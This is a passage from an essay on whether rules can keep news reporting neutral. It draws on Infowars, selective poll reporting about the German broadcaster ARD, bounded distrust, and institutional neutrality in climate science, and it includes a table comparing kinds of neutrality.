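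One of Alexander's readers objected that he had sampled Infowars only after a court had ordered its owner to pay $965 million for calling the Sandy Hook shooting a hoax, which might have made the site more careful. Alexander replied by looking at older articles, including the one about the FBI, and found that they too started from something true. But "nobody died at Sandy Hook" is false, even if someone sincerely infers it from a real statistic. A rule against false statements could cover it, and people could apply that rule by checking whether children had died there, without deciding which facts about the FBI were important. Alexander's argument is stronger for articles that leave readers to draw the false conclusion themselves.

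A more serious objection is that rules can deal with omissions too. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report of a poll about ARD, a public broadcaster that conservatives often accuse of leaning left. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents thought ARD's programmes were politically balanced, and that 22% thought they leaned left. It left out the 19% who thought they leaned right. Every number was correct, but the German Press Council reprimanded the newspaper.

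The council could apply a rule such as "if you report one side's answer to a poll question, report the other side's as well" without forming an opinion about whether ARD leans left. A left-wing newspaper that mentioned only the 19% would have broken the same rule. So although applying the rule takes some judgement, that judgement is less subjective than Alexander suggests.

The rule is easy to apply here because the poll itself determined which answers belonged together, but nothing similar determines which facts belong with the case of the doctor in Miami. A chapter excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, proposes digital tools that would show readers how representative an event in the news is. Such a tool might report how many healthy people die in any two weeks without having been vaccinated. But its designers would have to choose whether to compare the doctor with everyone, people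 of the same age, or only people who had the same rare clotting disorder, and these comparisons could give very different impressions. Alexander seems to be right that no rule can remove every misleading selection, but rules that remove some are still worth using.

Readers can also protect themselves if they know which rules a news source follows. *On Bounded Distrust*, a reply to another of Alexander's essays, agrees that people can learn a lot from a source they don't trust, but warns that this is difficult. If a newspaper slants its stories but never invents quotations, then "Senator says election was stolen" is good evidence that the senator said so but very little evidence that the election was stolen.

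### Neutral in which respect?

Each of these practices is meant to keep something different neutral, so it can succeed at that and still disappoint someone who expected another kind of neutrality.

| Practice | What it mainly tries to keep neutral | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC reports | Content: they recommend no policy | Which risks and scenarios to include |
| Fact-checking | Procedure: the same standards for every verdict | Which claims to check and how to divide them |
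| Equal time | Selection: the same space for each side | What the sides are |
| Wikipedia | Procedure: weight follows reliable sources | Which sources are reliable |
| Decoupling norms | Procedure: every claim gets a hearing on its merits | Which claims to raise |
| Contextualizing norms | Effect: no group suffers an unfair stigma | Which effects are unfair |
| Davis's relevance norms | Selection: include what the question requires | Which question people are asking |

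Sometimes one kind of neutrality rules out another. Wikipedia can't give views equal space and also weight them by their prominence in reliable sources, unless they are equally prominent. A fact-checker who applies the same standards to both parties will publish more unfavourable verdicts about one of them if it makes more false claims. If the fact-checker evened out the totals to avoid seeming partisan, the procedure would no longer be neutral.

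An organisation can also try to be neutral by not taking sides itself while letting its members do so. Burgess, in *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, argues that Americans have lost trust in climate science partly because they see its institutions as political, and that this perception is partly accurate. He thinks scientific institutions can employ people with strong public views, but shouldn't take official positions on contested moral or political questions unrelated to their basic functioning. An institute could then publish its forecast of sea-level rise and take no position on a carbon tax, while one of its scientists campaigned for the tax and another against it. The rule would be harder to apply to a proposal to cut the institute's funding for measuring sea level, because that contested political question also affects whether the institute can do its job.
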